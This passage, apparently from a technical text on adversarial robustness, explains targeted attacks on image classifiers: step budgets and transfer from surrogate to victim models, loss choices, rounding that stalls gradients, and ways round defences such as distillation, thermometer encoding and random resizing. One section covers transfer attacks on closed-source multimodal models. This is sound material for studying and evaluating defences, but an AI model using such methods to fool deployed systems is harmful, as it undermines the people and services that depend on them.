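So far the attacker has had the gradients of the model under attack. An attacker without those gradients can build the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and submit it to the victim, the model they want to fool. Targeted attacks had a reputation for almost never transferring from surrogate to victim. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that much of this reputation came from stopping the attacks too early. Researchers had copied their step budgets, typically 20 or fewer, from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly.

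Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet-style images with preset targets, limited the change to 16/255 and used steps of 2/255. To help the images transfer, they combined three known techniques: momentum, gradient smoothing, and random resizing and padding of the image at each step. They compared cross-entropy, a loss that simply raises the target class's logit, and Po+Trip, an earlier loss meant to stop the gradient from shrinking during the run. The table gives the targeted success rate on a DenseNet-121 for images built on a ResNet-50. Its last two columns give the average gain per doubling of the iteration budget over each stretch.

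| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Gain per doubling, 20 to 100 | Gain per doubling, 100 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% | 5.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 11.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Target logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% | 14.6 points | 5.8 points |

The three losses look nearly equal at 20 steps, but by 300 steps the target-logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the surrogate becomes confident. Stopping early can also make the worse method look better. When Zhao and colleagues built images on several surrogates at once, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy at 20 steps, averaging 56.8% to 51.6%, but lost at 100 steps, 84.4% to 87.7%.

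Success on the surrogate doesn't show whether an attack has run long enough to transfer to the victim. Cross-entropy and the target-logit loss both succeeded almost every time on the surrogate, but the target-logit loss gave the target class a much higher confidence and rank on the victim. Stopping as soon as the surrogate outputs the target class would therefore cut off most of the iterations that improve transfer. That rule is fine for a direct attack, which only needs one image that the attacked model classifies as the target.

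Because simple attacks were stopped too early, other teams believed they could not transfer to a chosen class, and built methods that train a separate image generator or set of classifiers for each target. Zhao and colleagues compared their simple target-logit attack with one of the generator methods. On a DenseNet-121, with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the generator had a success rate of 79.6% and the simple attack 75.9%. At the smaller perturbation limit of 8/255, the simple attack was ahead, at 44.5% to 37.5%. Running it for 300 steps took about three seconds per image on one graphics processor, so computing time was never much of an obstacle to testing the longer budget.

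Some pairs of models remained difficult after 300 steps. An Inception-v3 assigned the target class to only 9.4% of images built on the ResNet-50, up from 3.0% at 20 steps. The extra steps tripled the success rate, but three measurements are too few to tell whether it would level off at 10% or at 30%.

Budgets of 300 iterations later became common in this line of work. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, for example, uses 300 in its 2022 comparison of combined attacks.

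### More steps can also hurt

In a newer result, success stopped rising after 300 steps. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, built images on open models and tested them on six commercial systems that describe pictures in words. These systems have no fixed list of classes, so a language model judged whether the description of the altered image matched that of the target image. Mean success was 69.5% with 100 steps, 85.5% with 300, 82.5% with 400 and 84.5% with 500.

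With 100 image pairs for each of the six systems, each mean has a sampling error of about three points either way. The dip at 400 steps is no larger than that, though success fell on all six systems. The difference between 300 and 500 steps is too small to be meaningful. We can safely conclude that the gains ended at around 300 steps, and there is a hint that more steps may reduce success. Jia and colleagues do not explain the dip.

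There is a simple reason why it could happen. Each step improves the image for the surrogate, and nothing in the calculation refers to the victim. Write $m_t^A$ for the target margin on the surrogate and $m_t^B$ for the target margin on the victim. As long as no pixel is at its limit, one small step changes the victim's margin by roughly

$$\Delta m_t^B \approx \alpha \sum_j \frac{\partial m_t^B}{\partial x_j} \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left( \frac{\partial m_t^A}{\partial x_j} \right)$$

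If every pixel matters equally to the victim, the step helps when the best direction is the same for both models at more than half of the pixels and hurts when it is the same at fewer than half. The surrogate's margin can rise either way. Early steps may add patterns that many networks associate with the target class, while later gains may come from quirks of the surrogate. Because each pixel holds only one value, a late change that raises the surrogate's margin can undo an earlier one that worked on the victim.

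This resembles overfitting in ordinary training, where a model learns accidental details of its training data. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that, of the three transfer techniques, only random resizing and padding made a substantial difference by itself. They suggest that it helps by making the gradient less specific to the surrogate.

In a direct attack, extra steps can't lower the success rate as long as the evaluator keeps every successful image. In a transfer attack, the attacker usually submits only the final image, and an image that would have fooled the victim at step 200 may no longer fool it at step 400. It is fairer to choose the number of steps using other models and keep it unchanged for the victim than to submit the image from every step. Submitting every image changes the test because it gives the attacker repeated access to the victim.

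### Doubling the budget

Zhao and colleagues, citing Carlini and colleagues, point out that limiting iterations without checking convergence is a common mistake in robustness evaluations. The most direct way to check whether a run was too short is to make it longer. An evaluator can plot the targeted success rate against the number of steps, then double the budget on the same images and targets, and double it again if the success rate rises noticeably.

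It helps to decide beforehand what counts as a noticeable improvement, and to count how many failed pairs succeed in the longer run. The restart formula from the previous section also works here. If 500 randomly chosen image and target pairs fail at 100 steps and all of them fail again at 200, we can be 95% confident that doubling the steps would make the attack succeed on less than 0.6% of such pairs. With only 20 pairs that all failed both times, the limit is 14%, so doubling the steps could still bring a useful improvement.

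Zhao and colleagues chose 300 steps to ensure convergence, but by this test, the target-logit results above may not have converged by then. Between 100 and 300 steps, the success rate was still rising by nearly six points per doubling. The curve was flattening, so 600 steps might have added little, but these three values do not establish convergence.

A success curve can also be flat because the attack has not reached the target class yet. Suppose the average target margin climbs from −9 to −4 over the first 50 steps and to −1 by step 100. The success rate may be zero at both points, so doubling the number of steps seems to make no difference even though the attack is on course to succeed. Plotting the best target margin alongside the success rate shows this progress.

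### Is the loss still falling?

A second run is not always affordable, and the loss from the first one already says something about whether it had finished. Pintor and colleagues measure how much of the total improvement came at the very end. Let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss found up to step $i$. For a run of $n$ steps, they compute

$$D = \frac{\hat{L}^{(n-k)} - \hat{L}^{(n)}}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

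$D$ is the improvement over the last $k$ steps as a share of the improvement over the whole run. Computing it from the lowest loss so far, instead of the current loss, keeps a pixel that bounces back and forth from being mistaken for progress or decline. They use $k = 10$ and treat the run as unfinished if $D$ is 1% or more. The usual fixes for an unfinished run are more steps or a larger step size.

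For example, take a targeted run of 100 steps with the logit loss, which is the target margin with its sign reversed. The loss starts at 9.0, and the best value is 1.5 after 90 steps and 1.2 after 100. Then

$$D = \frac{1.5 - 1.2}{9.0 - 1.2} \approx 3.8\%$$

so the run is unfinished. At the same pace, the loss would reach zero after another 40 steps, and the image would then be at the edge of the target class. Progress often slows, so it may take longer, but a longer run is clearly worthwhile. If the best loss after 90 steps had instead been 1.21, $D$ would be about 0.1% and the run would pass.

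Since $D$ is relative to the whole run, a large early improvement can hide a small late one that matters. Suppose a network with large logits starts at a loss of 50 and reaches 0.7 after 90 steps and 0.3 after 100. The last ten steps contributed only 0.8% of the total decrease, so the run passes the test, but ten more at the same pace would bring the loss below zero and produce the target label. A run that ends this close to success is worth extending whatever the value of $D$.

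$D$ also depends on the length of the run. If the loss falls at a constant rate, $D$ equals $k/n$. For $n = 100$ and $k = 10$, that is 10%, well above the threshold. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is exactly 1%, so the run passes if the loss falls even slightly slower than average over the last ten steps. For long runs it makes sense to increase $k$ in proportion to $n$, for instance to $n/10$.

With Auto-PGD, the loss may also level off at the end only because the schedule has shrunk the steps. Doubling the iteration budget is a more reliable test in this case, since it also lengthens the phase of large steps.

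### A plateau is not a proof

When both tests pass, more steps of the same attack are unlikely to help much, but other changes may. The MNIST network with logit squeezing kept 39.0% accuracy after a 200-step attack from a single start, but lost most of that when the same attack was run from 10,000 starts. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of all these restarts for individual images on the related network with clean logit pairing. For some images, the attack found an adversarial example only from a good starting point. A typical run on such an image can converge properly without finding one.

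Using a different kind of attack does not necessarily solve this. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the slope from loss values at nearby points instead of computing the gradient. From a single start, it left the logit-squeezing network at 54.1%, far above the 5.0% that PGD reached with restarts. SPSA is also a local search, so it was hindered by the same bumps in the loss as PGD.

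An attack with useless gradients can pass both tests almost immediately. If the loss surface around the image is flat, the loss stays where it started, and doubling the budget changes nothing. $D$ is then zero divided by zero, which some programs may record as zero, making the run look finished. The loss should therefore fall clearly before it levels off. Even then, the plateau describes only one attack with one loss and one set of step sizes, and the target class may still be reachable elsewhere in the perturbation set.

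## When the loss or the gradient stalls the search

PGD takes the direction of every step from the gradient of a loss. That gradient can be zero, wrong or mostly noise even when the perturbation set contains an image that the model classifies as the target. Extra steps then only repeat the same faulty calculation. The cause can be a poor choice of loss or a layer in the model whose gradient is useless.

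### Three losses for the same target

An attacker aiming at class $t$ can raise its confidence $p_t$, lower the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$, or raise the target margin $m_t$. All three push toward the target label, but their gradients differ greatly in size. By the softmax formula, raising $z_t$ changes $p_t$ at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$, and raising another logit $z_i$ changes it at the rate $-p_t p_i$. Since $1-p_t$ is the sum of the other confidences, the chain rule gives

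$$\nabla p_t = p_t \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_i)$$

Dividing by $p_t$ gives the direction in which an attack on the cross-entropy moves:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_i)$$

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) derive an equivalent formula in *Logit Margin Matters*. For the target margin, let $r$ be the class with the highest logit apart from the target. Then

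$$\nabla m_t = \nabla z_t - \nabla z_r$$

Each bracket is a direction that raises the target relative to one rival. The weights on these directions add up to $p_t(1-p_t)$ for the confidence, $1-p_t$ for the cross-entropy and 1 for the margin. When the target's confidence is one in a million, these totals are about 0.000001, 1 and 1; when it is 99%, they are about 0.01, 0.01 and 1.

Consider how this affects a search with two classes, where the attack moves the image in proportion to the gradient. Suppose that following the margin's gradient raises the margin by 1 per unit of time, and that the run starts at a margin of −14, where the target's confidence is slightly under one in a million.

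| The attack follows | Time until the label changes | From there to 99% confidence | From there to 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1,200,000 | 108 | 1,013 |
| Cross-entropy | 15 | 103 | 1,005 |
| Target margin | 14 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

The target class's confidence is almost useless for guiding the search at the start. An attack using cross-entropy reaches the target label about as fast as one using the margin but then slows down, so cross-entropy is a poor choice when the confidence threshold is high.

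Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. Three used confidences directly, without taking a logarithm. On the hardest of the nine possible targets, attacks with these three losses succeeded in 17% to 59% of cases, depending on the loss and on how the attack kept pixels between 0 and 1. With random targets, they succeeded in 44% to 74%. Attacks with the other four losses, which used logits or logarithms, always succeeded. Each search took 200,000 steps, so the failures did not come from a small budget.

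Carlini and Wagner blame a gradient that averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A loss weight large enough to start the search is then far too large later on. They also apply this explanation to cross-entropy, but the formulas above show that it fits only the confidence. Cross-entropy succeeded every time in their tests, though with random targets it needed changes 20% to 27% larger than the margin loss did.

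### What changes when only the sign counts

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which hides part of the problem with small gradients. Since $\nabla p_t$ is $\nabla \log p_t$ times a positive number, PGD would take identical steps for the two losses in exact arithmetic. A gradient of one millionth works as well as a gradient of one until it rounds to zero or the attack uses its size, as it can with momentum. If an attack adds up raw gradients across steps, the large early ones outweigh the tiny later ones, and the image keeps moving in an outdated direction.

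Cross-entropy's weakness as an attack nears its target is clearest in transfer attacks, which have to continue well past the point where the surrogate changes its label. Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target logit's margin over the other classes rose quickly and levelled off at around 10, after which all the logits fell together.

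To fix this, they divided the logits by a constant $T$ before computing the cross-entropy. With $T = 5$, a lead of 10 becomes a lead of 2, so widening it still lowers the loss noticeably. The table gives the targeted success rate on a DenseNet-121 for images built using the ResNet-50.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.5$ | 13.2% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
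| Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ (ordinary) | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 2$ | 34.2% | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 100$ | 30.0% | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Target logit | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |

At 300 steps, changing only the constant $T$ raises the success rate from 42.7% to 77.8%, whereas the last 200 steps of ordinary cross-entropy added only 2.5 points. However, the best value of $T$ depends on the surrogate. For images generated with a VGG-16 and tested on a ResNet-50, $T = 5$ reached 6.9%, while the target-logit loss reached 11.6%.

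Weng and colleagues attribute the plateau to the vanishing gradient. But their attack also takes sign steps, so the gradient's shrinking size can't be the whole explanation. $T$ also changes the gradient's direction. At $T = 1$, the few competing classes with the highest logits get almost all the weight. At $T = 100$, all classes get nearly the same weight and their gradients roughly cancel, so the attack just raises the target's logit. That is why the last two rows of the table are so close.

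Untargeted cross-entropy has the opposite weakness. An attack that raises $-\log p_y$, the loss on the source class, follows

$$\nabla(-\log p_y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y)$$

and these weights add up to $1 - p_y$. On a model that is 99.9999% sure of the correct label, the gradient is at its smallest right at the start, where targeted cross-entropy has nearly its full weight.

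A stalled search can make a model look far more robust than it is. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100-step untargeted attacks on 15 defended CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. One model classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.1% under an attack with the cross-entropy loss and 40.1% under the same attack with the margin loss. On the other 14 models, the two losses gave results within three percentage points of each other, so a stall this severe seems to be uncommon among published defences.

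### When a small gradient becomes zero

Networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which round positive values below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. According to Yu and colleagues, $e^{-g}$ becomes exactly zero at $g \approx 103.3$. The threshold is 16.6 for 16-bit numbers and 744.4 for 64-bit numbers. If every entry of the gradient becomes zero, PGD stops, because the sign of zero is zero and no pixel moves. Each later iteration starts from the same image and computes the same zero gradient, so running 10,000 steps gives the same result as running one.

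Rounding causes trouble sooner than that. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so a computer stores $1 + e^{-17}$ as 1. With two classes, a target whose logit leads by 17 therefore has a computed confidence of exactly 100%. In the usual way of computing the targeted cross-entropy, the gradient term that raises the target's logit is then zero. The run continues using only the term that lowers the rival's logit, until that term also reaches zero at a lead of about 103.

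### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the early defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, owed its apparent strength largely to this kind of rounding. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its confidences on the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those confidences at the same temperature, and resets the temperature to 1 before using the second network on new images.

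During training, the second network has to produce confident predictions even though the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times as large. At temperature 1 the logits are no longer divided, so a gap that would have been 5 in an ordinary network is now 500. Since $e^{-500}$ is about $10^{-217}$, far below the smallest positive number a 32-bit float can represent, the network gives the source class a confidence of exactly 1 and every other class exactly 0.

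The target's confidence and the untargeted cross-entropy then both have a gradient of zero at the original image. The targeted cross-entropy keeps a usable gradient if the program computes $z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ directly, but loses it if the program computes the confidence first and then takes its logarithm. According to Carlini and Wagner, the attack from Szegedy's group, which lowers the targeted cross-entropy with a standard optimiser, stopped because its gradient had rounded to zero.

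In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$. The gradients available to the attacks shrank as well, so this steady decline is weaker evidence for a defence than it looks.

Carlini and Wagner's own attack used the margin loss, which is calculated without the softmax. It reached its target on every image under all three measures of the size of the change. With random targets, the average Euclidean change was 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network, compared with 1.76 on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60, compared with 0.33. Distillation therefore nearly doubled the average change the attack made to CIFAR-10 images, but Carlini and Wagner judged its value to be marginal.

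They also found that the older optimiser-based attack would work again if it divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax. The same change did not fix the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and they could not explain why. Using logits does not guarantee success either. An attack called JSMA, which picks a few pixels to change, compares how much a pixel raises the target's logit with how much it raises all the others together. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, although the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences, so JSMA failed even when it used logits.

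### When rivals take turns in the lead

The margin loss also has a weakness, because it depends on only one rival class at a time. Suppose the target's logit stays at 0, rivals $a$ and $b$ have logits 5 and 4.5, and the attacker controls two pixels. Raising pixel 1 by one step changes the logit of $a$ by −3 and that of $b$ by +1, while raising pixel 2 by one step changes $a$ by +1 and $b$ by −3.

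Since $a$ leads, a step on the margin loss raises pixel 1 and lowers pixel 2. This takes $a$ down to 1 but $b$ up to 8.5. Now $b$ leads, so the next step reverses both changes and returns to the starting point. Plain PGD repeats this cycle until the budget runs out, and smaller steps only make the swings smaller. Yet raising both pixels lowers both $a$ and $b$ by 2 per step, and the attack reaches the target class after three steps.

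Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) describe a real case of this in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, in which two CIFAR-10 classes alternated in the lead and the attack never reached its target. They found that such switching was not rare when they ran margin-loss attacks over a range of ε on 512 sampled images against an adversarially trained network. For 226 of the images, the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times at some ε. On a second network, the number was 265.

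Their minimal difference loss pushes down all the rivals that are ahead of the target at once:

$$L = \sum_{i \neq t} \max(0,\; z_i + \delta - z_t)$$

Here δ is a tiny constant that breaks ties. In the example, both rivals contribute and the attack raises both pixels. Ordinary cross-entropy would also raise both, since it gives weight to every rival and these two are close together.

Lin and colleagues tested the loss in 100-step targeted runs of Auto-PGD on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. At ε = 16/255, runs with this loss found between 0.6% and 4.5% more adversarial examples than runs with the best of three older losses, depending on the network. These gains are relative, so 4.5% means 1,045 successes instead of 1,000. They are modest, but switching to the new loss does not increase running time.

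Lin and colleagues' second change added less. It lets the image leave the perturbation set and adds a growing penalty to bring it back, instead of projecting it back after every step. When both attacks used the new loss, the attack with this change found on average only 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD, even though Lin and colleagues had tuned its settings separately for each defence. On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, the attack with both changes found 13.6% more than Auto-PGD with the margin loss, so most of that gain came from the new loss.

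### Losses that rescale the logits

The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, came with Auto-PGD and deals with the scale of the logits. Write $z_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th highest logit. The targeted version, which the attack tries to raise, is

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so distillation can't flatten it the way it flattens the softmax. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this scaling doesn't change its steps on the plain margin loss either. The ratio's numerator also compares the target only with the source class, so if the target has a logit of 3, the source class 2 and some other class 4, the ratio is positive even though the attack has not succeeded.

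Measurements give little reason to prefer DLR to the margin loss. In Lin and colleagues' targeted runs, the margin loss was the best of the three older losses on six of the seven CIFAR-10 networks and on ImageNet. In Yu and colleagues' untargeted tests, it reduced accuracy more than DLR did on all 30 models.

Yu and colleagues' own loss addresses rounding errors more generally. They bound the relative error of a gradient term by dividing the largest possible rounding error, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers, by the size of the term. A small term can therefore have a large relative error long before it becomes zero, and the error can flip the signs that PGD relies on. The remedy is to multiply all the logits by a well-chosen factor before computing the cross-entropy. An earlier version, MIFPE, scales them so that the two highest logits are exactly 1 apart. The 2025 version, T-MIFPE, recomputes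 the factor at every step. While a targeted attack has not yet succeeded, it uses

$$c = \frac{1}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}} \max\!\left(1,\; \lambda\,\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_t}\right)$$

where λ is the underflow limit, 103.3 for 32-bit numbers. Once the target leads, a second formula chooses the factor that makes the weight on its lead as large as possible. That should counter cross-entropy's loss of gradient near the goal.

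If the top two logits are 3.8 and 3.6 and the target's is −1.3, the factor is about 20, so the gap between the two leading rivals grows from 0.2 to about 4. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the second rival down 82% as hard as the first, but T-MIFPE pushes it less than 2% as hard. Until the attack succeeds, T-MIFPE therefore behaves almost like the margin loss on these logits, and it may have the same difficulty with rivals that take turns in the lead.

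Most of the measured benefit comes from rescaling the loss, whether with MIFPE or T-MIFPE. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, a 100-step untargeted attack left accuracy at 67.96% with cross-entropy, 66.70% with the margin loss, 65.96% with MIFPE and 65.95% with T-MIFPE. AutoAttack, which takes many times the computation, left it at 65.87%. The two rescaled losses were within 0.2 points of each other on every model, and T-MIFPE was slightly weaker on two ImageNet models. Yu and colleagues did not test the targeted version, so only theory supports its advantage there.

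### Layers with no useful derivative

A better loss doesn't help if the model masks the gradient. Athalye and colleagues sorted gradient masking by cause and devised a remedy for each kind. They call masking that follows from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients". A network can also learn misleading gradients during training without anyone intending it.

The simplest case is a layer whose output changes only in steps. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression and rounding to fewer colour levels have the same effect. An ordinary gradient attack on such a model gets a gradient of zero, so running it for more iterations doesn't help.

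Athalye and colleagues' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation or BPDA, runs the real model forward and replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth stand-in only when it computes the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in turns each jump into a ramp. Many defences clean up the image with a function $g$ before the classifier $f$ sees it, and the cleaned image resembles the original. The stand-in can then be a function that changes nothing, which gives

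$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The BPDA attack cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses that gradient to update the original. The forward pass has to run the real cleaning step, and only the backward pass can replace it with a stand-in. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. BPDA gradients are only approximate, so these attacks often need more iterations than usual, and the step count matters again once the gradient is informative.

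### Random layers

Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time the classifier runs. One rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size below 331 pixels, then adds random padding to bring it to 331. A gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next.

Averaging solves this. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, attacks the average output over the random draws $\tau$, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

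$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[f(\tau(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\nabla f(\tau(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla f(\tau_j(x))$$

Athalye and colleagues found $k = 10$ enough for a defence that switches off neurons at random.

Longer runs are a poor substitute for averaging the gradient over more draws, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation four times the true value. A single draw then gives the right sign 60% of the time, an average of 10 draws 79%, and an average of 100 draws 99%. Suppose also that the pixel moves in steps of 2/255 within ε = 8/255, and that its best value is at one edge of that range. With single draws, the pixel drifts toward that edge, but noise keeps moving it away, so in the long run it is there only 34% of the time, however many steps are added. With 10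 draws per step, the share rises to 73%.

An attack can also fail because it averages over too few random patterns. The researchers who proposed the rescaling defence had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns and called a broader attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set, so more steps would only have fitted those patterns more closely. Their own attack used fresh draws and reached every randomly chosen ImageNet target, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on ten draws out of ten.

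Some defences combine randomness with steps that have no usable derivative. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines one that hides random pixels and then reconstructs the image using such a step. The defence's inventors had used BPDA but had not averaged over the randomness, and they seem to have approximated the whole procedure. Each approximation adds error, so it makes sense to approximate only the reconstruction and use the true gradient for hiding pixels, which is differentiable.

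Averaging can also help with models that aren't random. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that earlier attacks added Gaussian noise to their inputs to get past jagged but deterministic gradients. Averaging over this noise smooths out bumps in the loss, whereas EOT estimates the behaviour of a model that is itself random.

### Long loops and flat regions

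A gradient can also become too small or too large to store during a very long calculation. Some defences run an optimisation loop that moves the image toward something more typical of the training data before classifying it. To differentiate through the loop, the attack has to multiply the derivatives of every round. If each round halves the gradient, one that starts at 1 is exactly zero in 32-bit numbers after 150 rounds. A gradient that doubles each round soon overflows.

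Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If a function $h$ produces such images from some code $v$, then $g(h(v)) = h(v)$, so the loop drops out of the calculation and the attack can adjust $v$ by ordinary gradient descent. In theory, this works against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. In practice, Defense-GAN finds the nearest image only approximately, so it altered the attack's images. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded on 45% of images, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partially.

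Flat regions and local minima can stall an attack even when every layer has a correct derivative. If the logits still change with the pixels and only the softmax has levelled off, switching to the margin loss restores the gradient. If the logits hardly change, every loss built on them is flat too, and the attack needs a new starting point outside the flat region or a method that doesn't use gradients. At a local minimum, every small move makes the loss worse, so extra steps of the same size keep the attack near it. A different loss may have no minimum at that point, and a restart may start where the gradient leads to the target.

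The attack itself can create the flat region. Carlini and Wagner describe a version of gradient descent that lets pixel values leave the allowed range and clips them only when computing the loss. Once a value is well beyond the limit, small changes to it don't affect the loss, so its derivative is zero and gradient descent can't bring it back. They avoid this by writing each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and searching over $w$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

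No single loss or starting point works for every image. In Lin and colleagues' tests, each attack succeeded on some images where all the others failed, and different random starts of the same attack also succeeded where other starts failed. If a long run with one loss fails to reach the target, a short run with a different loss is often a better use of the remaining budget than more steps with the first.

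## Why some target classes are harder to reach than others

Even with a good loss and a usable gradient, an attack may reach one target class almost every time and another almost never. On one handwritten-digit classifier, an attack turned 94.4% of the 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of the 7s into 9s. A failure on an easy target is more surprising than a failure on a hard one, so it helps to know how hard the target was when interpreting a failure. The difficulty comes partly from the network and partly from the attack, and a success rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

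### Success by source and target

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels at a time. On MNIST, it sets two pixels to full brightness at each step and stops when the network outputs the target class or 14.5% of the 784 pixels have been changed.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" reports attacks on 10,000 test images, each targeted at all nine wrong digits in turn. About 97% of these 90,000 attacks succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4% of the pixels. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard to reach as targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Pairs of source and target digits with low success rates also tended to need more changed pixels when the attack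 did succeed.

Papernot's team then tracked the network's confidence in each class during the attacks. Harder pairs required changing more pixels to leave the source class, but the further change needed to reach the target was about the same as for other pairs. The team connects this with the network's higher confidence in some source classes. That may explain why a 0 is a harder starting point than a 1, but it explains less well why some digits are hard to reach from many different sources.

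Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, ran JSMA on another MNIST network, with a similar limit of 15% of the pixels. In their results, which supplied the opening example, 9s were easier to turn into 7s than 7s into 9s, even though the attack can only brighten pixels and adding a stroke to a 7 can close the loop of a 9. How alike two digits look to a person is evidently a poor guide to how easily an attack can turn one into the other.

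### A measure of hardness

A success rate at a single limit gives an incomplete picture. If two pairs both reach 100%, one may still need three times as many changed pixels as the other. Papernot and colleagues therefore ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and combined the results into one number for each pair. If $\tau$ is the success rate and $\bar d(s,t,\tau)$ is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate, the hardness of target $t$ from source $s$ is

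$$H(s,t) = \int \bar d(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k)\,\frac{\bar d_{k+1} + \bar d_k}{2}$$

where $k$ runs over the $K = 9$ limits. Suppose that three successive limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average changes of 2%, 3% and 4% of the pixels. The hardness is then 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.4 × 3.5% = 2.4%.

This measure can mislead when some pairs never reach a high success rate, because it sums only over the success rates that the attack achieved and failures add nothing. Suppose the same three limits give a second pair success rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, with average changes of 2%, 4% and 8%. Its hardness is only 0.75%, so it appears easier than the first pair, although four attacks in five fail even at the highest limit. This hardly mattered on Papernot's network, because nearly all attacks succeeded well below the highest limit. On a more resistant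 network, a pair's hardness is meaningful only when reported with its highest success rate.

Calculating $H$ requires thousands of attacks. To predict hardness for a single image in advance, Papernot and colleagues propose an "adversarial distance", which is 1 minus the share of positive entries in the map that JSMA uses to choose its first pixels. If few pixels would help the target, the distance is close to 1. They found it accurate enough to predict hardness in their experiments. But it doesn't measure how much each pixel helps or how far the target's logit has to rise.

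### Do the hard targets stay the same?

The two MNIST studies found largely different targets hard to reach. If the difficulty came from the shapes of the digits, the same targets should be hard for different networks. The table compares the two studies on the five targets that Papernot's team singled out.

| Target digit | Papernot and colleagues | Average success in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
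| 0 | easy | 0.8% |
| 1 | very hard | 9.7% |
| 7 | very hard | 38.6% |
| 8 | easy | 47.9% |
| 9 | easy | 15.7% |

The digit 0 was an easy target in the first study but the hardest in the second. Source classes were more consistent, with 1 and 9 easy starting points in both studies and 2 a hard one.

Wei and colleagues also found that the easiest targets changed with training. After one pass through the training data, the easiest target was 8. After 10 passes, the easiest were 2, 3 and 8, and after 30 they were 2, 4 and 5. Halving or doubling the number of features in the first four layers also changed the order of difficulty. They attribute this to each network learning different features, which give the attack different gradients. A list of hard classes from one model is therefore of little use for another, even if both have learned the same task.

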